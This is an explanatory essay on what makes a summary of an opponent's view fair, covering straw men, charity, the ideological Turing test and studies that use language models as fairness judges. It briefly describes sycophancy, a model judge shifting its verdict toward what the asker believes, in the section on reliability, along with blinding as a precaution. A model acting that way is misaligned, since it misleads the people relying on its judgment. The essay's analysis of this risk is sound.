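# Can language models reliably judge whether a summary of an opponent's position is fair?

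## What makes a summary of an opponent's position fair?

A fair summary of an opponent's position is faithful to what the opponent said, complete on what matters, accurate about how strongly the opponent holds each claim, and not needlessly uncharitable. Philosophers who study argumentation have mostly examined unfair summaries, above all the straw man, a distorted version of a position that is easier to attack than the real one. People in heated disputes now also give language models, the programs behind chatbots, the other side's text and their own summary of it, and ask whether the summary is fair. How useful the answer is depends on the model and on what "fair" means, which philosophers do not fully agree on.

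An invented case shows where the difficulties lie. An expert on artificial intelligence writes:

> I think there is perhaps a one in ten chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. That is a guess, but it justifies mandatory safety testing before release, though not a halt. A halt would lose us a great deal in medicine, and I doubt anyone could enforce it. Testing is hardly a radical idea, since we have always tested powerful technologies before selling them.

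A critic of mandatory testing wants to answer her and begins by restating her view. Here are five ways to do it.

| Label | The critic's summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "She guesses at a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe. She thinks that is enough for mandatory testing before release but not for a halt, which would be costly and hard to enforce." | Fair |
| S2 | "She expects AI to end in catastrophe and wants nothing released until someone has proved it safe." | Exaggerated |
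| S3 | "She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at perhaps one in ten and calls for mandatory testing before release." | Key qualification missing (no halt) |
| S4 | "She wants mandatory testing because, she says, we have always tested powerful technologies before selling them." | Weak man |
| S5 | "She argues that independent testing costs little next to a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and that a halt would only push development into countries with laxer rules." | Improved beyond what she said |

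Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary. S2 is unfaithful. So is S5, even though it makes the expert look good, because she never mentioned the cost of testing, independent testers or other countries. S3 is faithful but has low coverage, which is the share of the source's main points that a summary includes. If the expert's main points are the estimate, the call for testing, the rejection of a halt and the reasons for rejecting it, S1 covers all four and S3 covers two. This share can mislead because some points matter more than others. Dropping only her reasons against a halt would do little harm, but dropping only the rejection itself would let readers assume she wants AI development stopped. S1 omits her remark about past technologies, but that doesn't make it a worse summary.

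Strength of commitment is how firmly an author stands behind a claim. The expert says "perhaps" and calls her figure a guess, but in S2 the critic presents it as an expectation. Argumentation theorists prefer to speak of commitments rather than beliefs because, as Lewiński explains in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), other people have access only to what an arguer has expressed, not to the mental state behind it. A summary should therefore be judged against the text and its context. Charity, the last ingredient, means choosing the more reasonable reading where the text allows several.

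### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Logic textbooks define the straw man in much the same terms. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) builds on three conditions from Johnson and Blair's textbook. The critic attributes a position to someone, that person's real position is different, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though it were the real one. The paper's easiest example concerns alcohol. A citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertisements on radio and television because they encourage teenagers to drink, often with disastrous consequences. An industry representative answers that you cannot get people to give up drinking, since they have been doing it for thousands of years, but the citizen had not proposed that.

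The representative's reply does give some reason to doubt the ban. Teenagers are people, so if nobody can get people to stop drinking, nobody can get teenagers to stop either. A reply can misreport a position and still raise a relevant objection, so anyone judging fairness has to spot the misreport and not excuse it because the objection has merit.

A summary can distort an opponent's argument without changing its conclusion. In a case that Walton and Macagno take from Lewiński and Oswald, a speaker calls the government's social policies inefficient because several scientific studies, including a recent one, have exposed their faults. The opponent finds it funny that anyone would conclude this from "just one scientific study". In another case, a speaker explains that a motion failed despite a majority in favour because too few members were present. The opponent laments that majority rule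 no longer applies in parliament, treating a rule with familiar exceptions as if it had none. Both distortions are easy to miss because they change a quantity or a qualification but keep the same subject. The critic in S2 does the same to the expert's "perhaps". Even an exact quotation can misrepresent an opponent. Walton and Macagno describe "wrenching from context", in which a critic keeps the opponent's words but alters their surroundings until the meaning changes.

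For a long time, textbooks described the straw man only as a distortion of an opponent's position. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added a form that requires no distortion. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) restates the distinction as one between misrepresenting the strength of a particular argument and misrepresenting the strength of the whole opposition by choosing a weak opponent to answer. The result of the second is usually called a weak man, a real but poor argument presented as the other side's best or only one.

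A critic can do this to a single author as well as to a camp. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), imagine a defender of local food who argues that it uses less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels shorter distances and supports farming communities. The critic refutes only the claimed fuel savings in transport, then declares the whole movement ludicrous. S4 works the same way. The expert did say that we have always tested powerful technologies, but her case rests on the one-in-ten figure, and the claim about testing is her weakest, since many early cars and X-ray machines went on sale with little or no safety testing.

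Aikin and Casey also describe the hollow man, an invented position that a critic attributes to a vaguely specified opponent, often with the words "some say". A judge has no source to check a hollow man against. Someone who asks a model whether a description of "what the other side thinks" is fair, but names no author, may be asking about a hollow man without knowing it.

Aikin and Casey think that selecting a weak argument is a fallacy only when the critic uses it to close the discussion early or to suggest that the opponent is not competent enough to deserve an answer. In one of their dialogues, about arguments against gay marriage, a speaker mentions a blogger who feared that legalizing it would leave nothing to stop him from marrying his box turtle. She answers this silliest argument first but does not pretend that it represents the rest. Similarly, S4 would have been fair if the critic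 had written "one of her weaker arguments is that we have always tested powerful technologies". So a judge needs to know how the critic goes on to use the summary.

The judge also needs the expert's original statement. A straw man works only if the audience doesn't notice the misrepresentation, and Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that people can notice it only if they know what the correct representation would be. Without the original, most readers would find S1 and S5 equally sensible.

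### Where charity and faithfulness conflict

The philosopher Michael Scriven made the classic plea for charity in 1976, when he advised readers to look for "the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation" of a passage, even if that means slightly rewording it. He thought fairness required this, and that it was also prudent, because an opponent caught out on a technicality can simply rephrase. *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (Stevens, 2025) gives two more arguments. The first is that people tend to settle on the weaker reading of an argument when they dislike its conclusion, and deliberately looking for the stronger reading keeps them from missing a good reason that someone has put badly. The second, a moral argument, is that anyone who argues with another person relies on that person to take their reasons seriously, and is free-riding if they don't do the same in return.

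Scriven's readers soon objected to the rewording. "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" wrote Ralph Johnson in 1981, in a passage that Lewiński quotes. Johnson complained that a critic who supplies the missing reasoning is constructing an argument instead of analysing one. Walton and Reed similarly argued that a reader who fills in an unstated premise to help the author may attribute to them something they never endorsed, which amounts to a friendly straw man. Trudy Govier proposed a more moderate rule, under which readers first consider evidence from the text and its context, including irony, qualifications and presuppositions, and use charity only to choose between readings that this evidence supports equally well.

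The expert's remark about past technologies shows how small the difference between a fair summary and an unfair one can be. A critic might report that "she claims no powerful technology has ever gone on sale untested". This follows her wording to the letter, but it is uncharitable and unfair, because people who say "we have always done this" usually mean a custom and would admit exceptions. "She points to a custom of testing powerful technologies before sale" interprets her both charitably and faithfully. "She points out that makers of drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe" may be meant generously, but it misreports her by replacing her argument with a better one, using examples she did not give.

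A steel man is the strongest version of a position that a critic can construct, and it may go beyond what the position's holder said. Aikin and Casey call the practice iron manning and treat it sympathetically. People who want the truth benefit from facing the strongest opponent available, and they may have to construct one if they don't meet one. Teachers often do this. In one example, a student objects to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked readers to choose principles of justice without knowing who they would be. The student wonders how we could know what we would want if we knew nothing about ourselves, and the professor turns this into a claim about how social relations make us who we are. The professor's version stretches what the student meant, but the student learns something from it.

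Their cautionary example begins with a television interview broadcast in January 2012, in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's refusal ever to raise taxes fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had, and a blogger then defended him by arguing that taxes had fallen overall in the Reagan years. That is a much better claim, but Cantor had not made it, and the blogger used it to accuse Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's generosity to Cantor created a straw man of Stahl, because anyone who reads only the improved version will conclude that her accurate objection was wrong.

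S5 carries the same risk. It is honest and useful when the critic offers it as a suggestion ("a stronger case for her view would be…"). But if the critic introduces it with "she argues", anyone who has already objected to what the expert really said looks like a careless reader. And if the critic then refutes the point about laxer countries, the critic has refuted a claim she never made.

Lewiński thinks any third party who judges a dispute faces this kind of trade-off. Suppose someone defends the claim that the weekend "wasn't that bad" by saying that "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert. In logic "some" can mean one person, but in ordinary talk it suggests at least three. Both readings are plausible, but the claim is easier to defend on the first. A judge who adopts the logical reading makes the critic's objection look misdirected, while one who adopts the ordinary reading makes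 the defender look evasive. Accepting both doesn't help, because the two sides would then be discussing different claims. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity.

"Perhaps one in ten" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that one in ten is the expert's best estimate, or that the risk might be as high as that. If the critic writes "she estimates the risk at ten per cent" and the expert protests that she meant an upper limit, a judge who charitably accepts her protest has in effect ruled against the critic.

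Lewiński proposes that judges use charity sparingly. They should settle as much as they can from the text and context, then look for a reading that both sides accept, and turn to charity only if doubt remains. Even then, they should extend it to only one party, the defender in settings meant to build up a position and the critic in settings meant to test it. He sees little reason to reward vague authors, since vagueness lets people convey a strong message and retreat to a weak one under pressure. More contestably, he holds that arguers owe each other no charity, because a dispute is partly a contest and each side may press the easiest objection that a plausible reading allows. Stevens disagrees and treats charity as a duty between arguers that other considerations can outweigh.

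The "strongest" reading can also be ambiguous. One of Lewiński's examples is "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means someone who has lied once, the premise is easy to defend but the argument is poor, since almost everyone has lied once. If it means a habitual liar, the argument is good but the speaker has much more to prove. A critic could sincerely call either reading the strongest. Telling a person or a machine to "be charitable" doesn't specify which one to choose.

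Stevens distinguishes two kinds of charitable reading. In egocentric charity, readers look for a version of the position that they themselves would find convincing. In emic charity (she borrows "emic" from anthropology), they look for the version that shows why the author finds it convincing, given how the author sees the world. Egocentric charity produces summaries like S5, in which a critic who thinks in costs and benefits attributes the same reasoning to the expert. Stevens considers this harmful because the expert's own reason drops out of the discussion, and she seems ungrateful if she objects. Stevens cites work by Lockard on how mainstream readers do this to minority speakers, assimilating an unfamiliar argument to something they already accept. But a reader who uses only emic charity explains why someone believes a thing without considering whether it might be true. Stevens therefore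 recommends doing both, starting with the author's outlook. For someone who only has to report a position, the emic step is the relevant one.

### Two practical standards

Neither of the two best-known tests of fair restatement starts from a definition. Each hands the verdict to people on the other side.

The older one goes back to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned Rapoport's advice into four rules in his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, and he recommends them as the best antidote to the tendency to caricature an opponent (The Marginalian, 2014). Under the first rule, critics should re-express the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I’d thought of putting it that way." Steele lists the other three. Critics should name points of agreement, especially unusual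 ones, and mention anything they have learned from the target. They may offer a rebuttal only after that.

Only the first of these rules tests the summary, while the rest govern the critic's conduct. The case for it is strong because nobody knows the position better than the person who holds it, and a target who has just thanked the critic cannot easily complain of a straw man. In the invented case, the rule excludes S2 and S4, and very probably S3.

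S5 is the difficult case, because the expert might well be delighted with it. Lewiński describes a similar exchange, in which an arguer struggles to clarify a vague claim, a bystander offers a much better version, and the arguer gratefully says that this is what she was trying to say. He doubts that anyone can then identify her "real position", and he thinks it is poor method to leave the judgment to the person being judged. An author may also reject a summary that is accurate but unflattering. The first rule therefore requires more than fairness, since a fair summary can be dull, but meeting it does not guarantee fairness, since an author may be grateful for an unfaithful summary.

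The economist Bryan Caplan devised the other test in a blog post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, also an economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the reverse. Caplan doubted this and proposed joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists who had doctorates. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and an audience of libertarian readers. Caplan named this the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human being. A person passes if they can "state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents".

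Caplan's ideological Turing test is attractive because it measures how well people understand their opponents instead of taking their word for it, and because the outcome doesn't depend on a single author who may be touchy or grateful. He attached conditions, for instance that the contestants should come from the same field, because an economist's ignorance of a particular political philosopher proves little. The test is also easy to run badly. When the libertarian legal scholar Ilya Somin tried to argue as a liberal, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that this was partly because they already knew he was a libertarian and were wary.

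Noah Smith, another economist, objected on his blog Noahpinion (2014) that people can pass the test without understanding anything, because an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers that a good mimic can memorise. To illustrate, he copied a paragraph on the axiom that "humans act" from the website of an institute devoted to the Austrian school of economics, admitted that it made no sense to him, and bet that Austrian judges might well prefer it to what a sincere but less well-read believer would write. A commenter replied that the same objection would apply to almost every exam. Smith also objected that, in practice, people invoke the test to make opponents adopt their vocabulary and premises before the argument begins.

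The test has a more basic limit when used to judge summaries. It shows whether someone can speak for a camp, but a summary has to report one author's position. A critic could pass as a supporter of AI regulation for an hour and still misrepresent this expert, who hedges more than many of her allies. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes the test as similar to steelmanning in motivation but different in how it works. One difference is that real believers use bad arguments as well as good ones, so a contestant who offers only the best arguments might be recognized as an impostor.

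### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it replies to a user's typed request (the prompt). A model judge is a language model used to score, compare or label texts.

One method is to give the model the expert's statement and one summary and ask for a score, such as a fairness rating from 1 to 5. A score is convenient, but very different faults can lead to the same number. S3 and S5 might both get a 3, one for an omission and the other for an invention. A second method is to supply two summaries and ask which is fairer. This avoids having to define what a 3 means, but one summary wins even when both are bad, as with S2 and S4, so a win for S4 would not mean it was fair. The third method is to ask the model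 to label every claim in the summary that the statement does not support, every main point that is missing, and every change in strength. Labels take longer to read than a score or a comparison, but a person can check each one against the text.

Which faults a model catches this way depends on which ones the prompt lists. A model told to look only for unsupported claims would find no fault in S3 or S4. It might also miss the error in an online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of Caplan's *The ideological turing test* (2011). The abstract opens by asserting that liberals understand conservative thought more accurately than conservatives understand liberal thought. That claim appears in the post, but it is Krugman's, and Caplan wrote the post to dispute it.

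A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when only irrelevant things change, and valid if it gives the verdict that the right standard of fairness calls for. The order of two summaries in the prompt is irrelevant, and a judge that favours a text because of where it appears has a position bias. Which side the asker is on is also irrelevant. The asker effect is the change in a verdict when the prompt labels the same position as the asker's instead of the opponent's. One possible cause is sycophancy, a shift in the answer toward what the asker believes or wants. An obvious precaution is blinding, which means removing from the prompt who wrote what and which side the asker is on.

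How often a judge contradicts itself limits how accurate it can be. Suppose it compares many pairs of summaries, each pair in both orders, and one summary in each pair really is fairer. Let *f* be the fraction of pairs on which its choice flips when the order changes. It is right exactly once on each of those pairs, and right both times or wrong both times on the rest. Its overall accuracy is therefore between *f*/2 and 1 − *f*/2. A judge that flips on 20 per cent of pairs can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. A judge that never flips can have any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, so perfect consistency does not show whether its choices are correct. For example, a model that preferred S5 to S1 in every order, under every wording and for every user would be completely reliable but, by the definition of a fair summary given at the outset, always wrong.

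Validity is harder to test because someone first has to decide what the right verdict is, and different standards of fairness can give different verdicts. S5 fails the faithfulness standard, yet the expert might thank the critic for it, and her allies might think its author was one of them. A user who asks a model only "Is this fair?" has not told it which standard to apply.

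## Who decides what is fair, and do models agree with them?

To check whether a model's verdict is valid, researchers need something to compare it with. They can ask the person whose position is being summarized, or other people who hold the same position. They can also pay neutral annotators, who have no stake in the dispute, to label the summaries, or plant errors in a good summary so that they know the right answer in advance. These methods can produce different verdicts, and not only on S5, the critic's improved version of the AI expert's view. Some of the expert's allies would accept S4 because they use that argument themselves, and a hurried annotator might pass S3 because everything in it is true. A claim that a model "agrees with people" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which people, and what the researchers asked them.

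### The person summarised

An author knows best what she meant, but she also cares how she comes across. Suppose the critic writes of the expert, "She would base a mandatory rule on a figure that she herself calls a guess." The expert's statement supports every word, but she might still reject the summary because it makes her sound reckless.

Partisans show a similar tendency when they judge the news. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 poll about the BBC. Among left-wing respondents, 41 per cent thought it leaned right and 9 per cent left. Among right-wing respondents, 50 per cent thought it leaned left and 14 per cent right. Many people on at least one side must be mistaken. Similarly, a summary of a debate may be fair to both camps even if it angers them both.

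Participants' own endorsement was nevertheless the measure of success in the best-known experiment on AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system to write statements on which a divided group might agree. It goes by the name of the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) sets out the steps:

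1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. Another, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank the leading statements and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised set.
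4. They rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, which is a modest majority.

That preference is hard to interpret as a judgment of fairness. A participant may pick a statement because it captures her view, because it reads better, or because it has changed her mind. Tessler and colleagues found that participants' views often moved towards a shared position. Someone whose opinion has shifted towards a statement will endorse it, even if it doesn't describe what she thought beforehand. The researchers had also tuned the drafting model on statements that participants rated highly.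 This training rewards whatever people approve of, and the expert might approve of S5. The statements also expressed what a group had in common, so nobody had to decide whether an opponent had described them correctly.

Later critics object to relying on endorsement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews several of them, including Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. A common theme is that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how others represent their contributions. For the AI expert, this would mean marking the phrase she objects to and pointing to the line it misreports. A third party can check such an objection, but not a bare "that isn't what I think".

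*Habermolt* (2026) explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives, because AI mediators save work for the mediator but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. When a representative accepts a statement, the endorsement comes from a model standing in for the person, so someone still has to find out whether the person would have agreed.

### People who share the position

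People who share an author's position are easier to find than the author, and Caplan's ideological Turing test relies on their judgment. Researchers have since run several versions of the test, with results that at first look contradictory.

In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) ran an imitation game with incentives, in which partisans on both sides of the American health care debate described the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance law. Yeomans used language-processing algorithms to compare the imitations with genuine arguments. Partisans had only a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' arguments or to tell genuine arguments from imitations. Politically sophisticated people described their own side better, but not the other side. The imitations also tended to be less extreme than the real arguments, whereas a textbook straw man exaggerates.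 A judge that looks only for exaggeration would therefore miss a summary that misreports a position by making it milder.

Mastroianni and two colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019, they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because…" or "I'm a Democrat because…", so about half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans then each read 16 statements, a mixture of real and fake ones from both parties, and earned money for every statement they correctly identified as real or fake.

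The readers did no better than chance, even on statements presented as coming from their own party. Their most common mistake was accepting fake statements as genuine. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and strong partisans did no better or worse than moderates. The writers were no better at predicting which of their statements readers would believe.

A statistical classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples which words go with which label) identified about 70 per cent of the statements correctly, so real and fake statements did differ, and the readers missed the difference. The difference may have had little to do with the content of the views, since sincere people might, for example, tell more rambling stories about their own lives. The researchers also gave 48 statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, when they believe it ran on GPT-4. It accepted even more fakes than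 the human readers did, including an obvious parody of a Democrat. That model is now old, but the result illustrates that a text can sound like a member of a camp without representing the camp's views.

*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) tested whether people could give reasons that their opponents would agree with. Its 600 participants, 100 from each side of disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, each gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons without knowing who had written them, and each reason was rated by ten people from each side. A reason written by an opponent passed if people who held the position agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54 per cent of these reasons passed on vaccines,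 about 65 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism.

The pass mark made a great difference. When Brand and colleagues instead required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", only 32 per cent of the reasons that vegans wrote on behalf of non-vegans passed. The vegans' imitations were not especially bad, since non-vegans gave an average of only 4.49 on a seven-point scale even to reasons for eating meat that other non-vegans had written. Anyone who uses a position's supporters to judge summaries of it should therefore first measure how those supporters rate sincere statements of their own view.

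The researchers also edited the reasons before showing them to raters. Many writers had made sarcastic or insulting remarks about their opponents, and some had referred to them as "they". The researchers removed the insults and put everything in the first person, so a jibe about idiots who expect a vaccine to make them magnetic became a plain statement of that fear. This was sensible for testing whether people know the other side's reasons, but in a study of fair summaries it would remove part of what the judge has to detect, since a needlessly uncharitable tone is one way of being unfair.

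These studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mastroianni's data could support either conclusion, since the imitations fooled every group of readers but not the classifier. Yeomans used an algorithm to compare imitations with genuine arguments, while Brand and colleagues asked raters whether they agreed with the reasons given. Raters can agree with a reason that almost nobody on their side would think of, or disagree with one that their side often gives. The topics also differed, and Mastroianni suggests that it may matter whether people list arguments or write a whole statement.

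None of these studies asked allies to judge a summary of what one particular author wrote. A supporter of AI regulation who had not read the expert's statement would not know whether she had written "perhaps". If he did read it, he would be doing the same job as a neutral annotator, but he would also have a side to defend.

### Neutral readers and planted errors

Neutral annotators compare the summary with the source and have no reason to protect either side, but whether they notice a distortion depends partly on how the critic words it. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) tested this in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, using three experiments with French material. Readers found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked the other speaker's argument than when it attacked the standpoint. They also found it less acceptable when the word *puisque* ("since") introduced the distorted claim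 than when the claim followed the rest of the reply without it. *Puisque* signals that the speaker is attributing the reason to someone else, which seems to make readers more wary.

In the third experiment, readers were more accepting of a straw man based on what the speaker had said outright than of one based on what she had only implied. When someone says that having a child brings a lot of financial charges, a critic can turn this into "financial ruin" or "it's only about the money". Readers are more likely to accept the reply about ruin because it keeps most of the original wording and exaggerates one phrase. A critic of the AI expert could do the same by changing "perhaps a one in ten chance" to "at least a one in ten chance".

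Still, readers are generally not easy to fool. Schumann (2022) notes in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* that participants in the earlier experiments easily spotted fallacious replies and always agreed less with the people who made them. But lower agreement is weaker evidence than identifying the misrepresentation. A reader may feel that a reply is off without being able to say which words misreport the other speaker, which an annotator must be able to do.

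Longer summaries bring another difficulty. In most datasets for testing faithfulness, people give each summary a single label, "faithful" or "unfaithful". In principle, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

They had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families label each sentence of the summaries in four such collections. They then scored each summary by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence labels. The minimum applies the strict rule, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0, while the mean gives partial credit and scores it 0.67. If annotators followed the strict rule, their labels should match the minimum better than the mean.

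On two of the collections, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the human labels correlated more strongly with the mean of the sentence labels than with the strict rule's result for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. HaluEval is by far the largest collection, with 20,000 summaries. On it, the sentence labels from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation with the human labels of 0.47 under averaging and 0.39 under the strict rule.

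Errors by the models could produce the same pattern. One false alarm sets the strict score to 0 but barely changes the mean, so the mean might do better even if people had applied the rule faithfully. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often the models could mislabel a sentence without undermining the conclusion. An annotator who could not see the models' answers then labelled 492 sentences by hand, and every model's error rate was below the limit. For summaries that people had called faithful although all five models had flagged at least one sentence, an annotator also checked a sample of the flagged sentences against the source.

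| Collection | Share of "faithful" summaries in which all five models flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences that the annotator found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The samples are small, and the rest of the evidence relies on fairly small models to label sentences. But a person confirmed most of the flagged errors, which included overstatements and claims attributed to the wrong source.

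This affects how researchers rank model judges. Suppose the critic's summary consists of S1 and one more sentence, "She wants the government to run the tests." The expert never said who should run them. An annotator who forms an overall impression may well call the summary faithful, and a model that flags the invented claim would then lose a point for disagreeing with the annotator. Across a whole benchmark, the judge that agrees best with people may simply be the one that overlooks the same errors they do.

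The strict rule isn't right for fairness either. An invented detail about who runs the tests matters less than an invented demand for a halt, and neither the minimum nor the mean reflects this difference. Annotators need to be told which points matter most or decide for themselves, and they may then disagree for good reasons.

Planting errors avoids most of these problems with annotators. If researchers take S1 and replace "guesses at" with "is certain of", they know what is wrong and where, and they don't need anyone's opinion. But the method covers only faults that someone thought of planting, and those may be cruder than the ones a partisan makes in earnest. The original summary can also contain a fault that nobody noticed, and a judge that finds it gets a worse score. Planting also can't settle cases like S5, where people disagree about whether the change is a fault.

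### DeliberationBank and its 4,500 annotators

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers one of the largest direct comparisons between model judges and people. It is about public consultations, in which officials may receive thousands of comments and need a short, balanced account of them. The summaries cover many people's views and were not written by an opponent, but the comparison is still relevant because the annotators judged the summaries from the standpoint of people with their own opinion on the question.

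The researchers chose ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, such as tariffs and tipping, and collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each. Five models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus) then summarised batches of these opinions. The batches varied in size, and each model summarised each batch three times, producing 750 summaries.

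The 4,500 annotators were a separate group, and six of them judged each summary. Each annotator first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how suitable it would be as a basis for policy. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four qualities. The researchers call the collection of opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

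The researchers tested models as judges on 900 of the 4,500 sets of ratings, giving general-purpose models the same material and guidelines that the annotators had received. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. No model reached 0.4 on any quality. When rating single summaries, models did best on representing the annotator's opinion and on suitability for policy, at around 0.30 to 0.35. Correlations were mostly lower for comparisons, although informativeness reached about 0.37. Larger models agreed with people more than smaller ones did, and the smallest versions of Qwen3 did poorly on everything.

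The researchers trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, on the other 3,600 sets of ratings. They built it on DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies and scores text instead of writing it. It reads the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and produces four scores between 0 and 1. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the general-purpose models took more than eight.

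Two features of the design limit what these numbers show about fair summaries. The annotators were not the people whose opinions the models had summarised, so a summary could report every opinion in its batch accurately and still fail to represent an annotator who thought something else. Also, neither the annotators nor the model judges saw the original opinions, so they couldn't check whether the summaries were faithful. A model given the expert's statement along with S2 has a quite different task, and the low correlations don't show that it would get that task wrong.

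The researchers used DeliberationJudge to test whether models neglect minority opinions. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether most Americans would disagree with them. People who said yes received lower scores for representation, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also automatically identified unusual opinions by how much their wording and content differed from the others. These scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002.

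The two minorities hardly overlapped. One person who was unsure about the effect of tariffs felt out of step, although many others had written much the same. Another argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race, an extremely rare view, but did not think it was unusual. This makes it harder to let allies decide what is fair, since people may not know who shares their position. The gaps come from DeliberationJudge's scores, not from people's ratings. If DeliberationJudge gives low scores to hesitant or unusual writing for some other reason, it would produce the same gaps.

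### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A correlation of 0.35 is low, but it may understate how well the models judge fairness, because the ratings they had to match were probably noisy. One annotator may be tired, another may use 3 where someone else would use 4, and the same person might give a different rating a week later. Even a perfect judge couldn't predict this variation, so its correlation with the ratings would also fall below 1.

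Statisticians have a formula for this effect, which they call attenuation. It treats each score as a true value plus a random error that has nothing to do with anything else. The reliability of a set of scores then becomes a number from 0 to 1, the share of their variance that comes from the true values. It is also the correlation one would expect between two independent ratings of the same items. Random errors increase the spread of both sets of scores but don't make them rise and fall together, so they lower the correlation:

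*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the model's scores)*

Suppose the true correlation between a model's judgments and people's is high, at 0.8, and the reliability is 0.3 for the human ratings and 0.9 for the model's. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.42. With ratings this noisy, even a model whose underlying judgments matched people's exactly would reach only about 0.52.

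The reliabilities in this example are invented, and DeliberationBank can't easily supply real ones. Each item in it pairs a summary with one person's opinion, and only that person rated it. Six people rated each summary, but each compared it with their own opinion, so two of them may give it very different ratings and both be right. The researchers defend single ratings by citing earlier studies in which such labels were good enough to train on. That is a fair defence of the training data, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but the same errors lower the correlation in a test that compares scores item by item.

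Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain the general-purpose models' low correlations, because all the judges were compared with the same ratings. By the formula, a judge's correlation can't exceed the square root of the human ratings' reliability. DeliberationJudge's correlation of 0.48 therefore implies a reliability of at least about 0.23, and shows that the general-purpose models' correlations could have been much higher. If their scores were about as consistent as DeliberationJudge's, the gap between 0.20 and 0.48 reflects a real difference in how well they predicted these annotators' ratings.

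It is less clear whether the difference is in judging fairness. Unlike the general-purpose models, DeliberationJudge was trained on ratings from people in the same study who answered the same ten questions. The researchers also split the data randomly by annotation, not by summary. Each summary had six annotators, so nearly every summary in the test had probably also appeared in the training data with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could have learned which summaries people liked, or that they liked long ones, without getting better at judging whether a summary represents someone.

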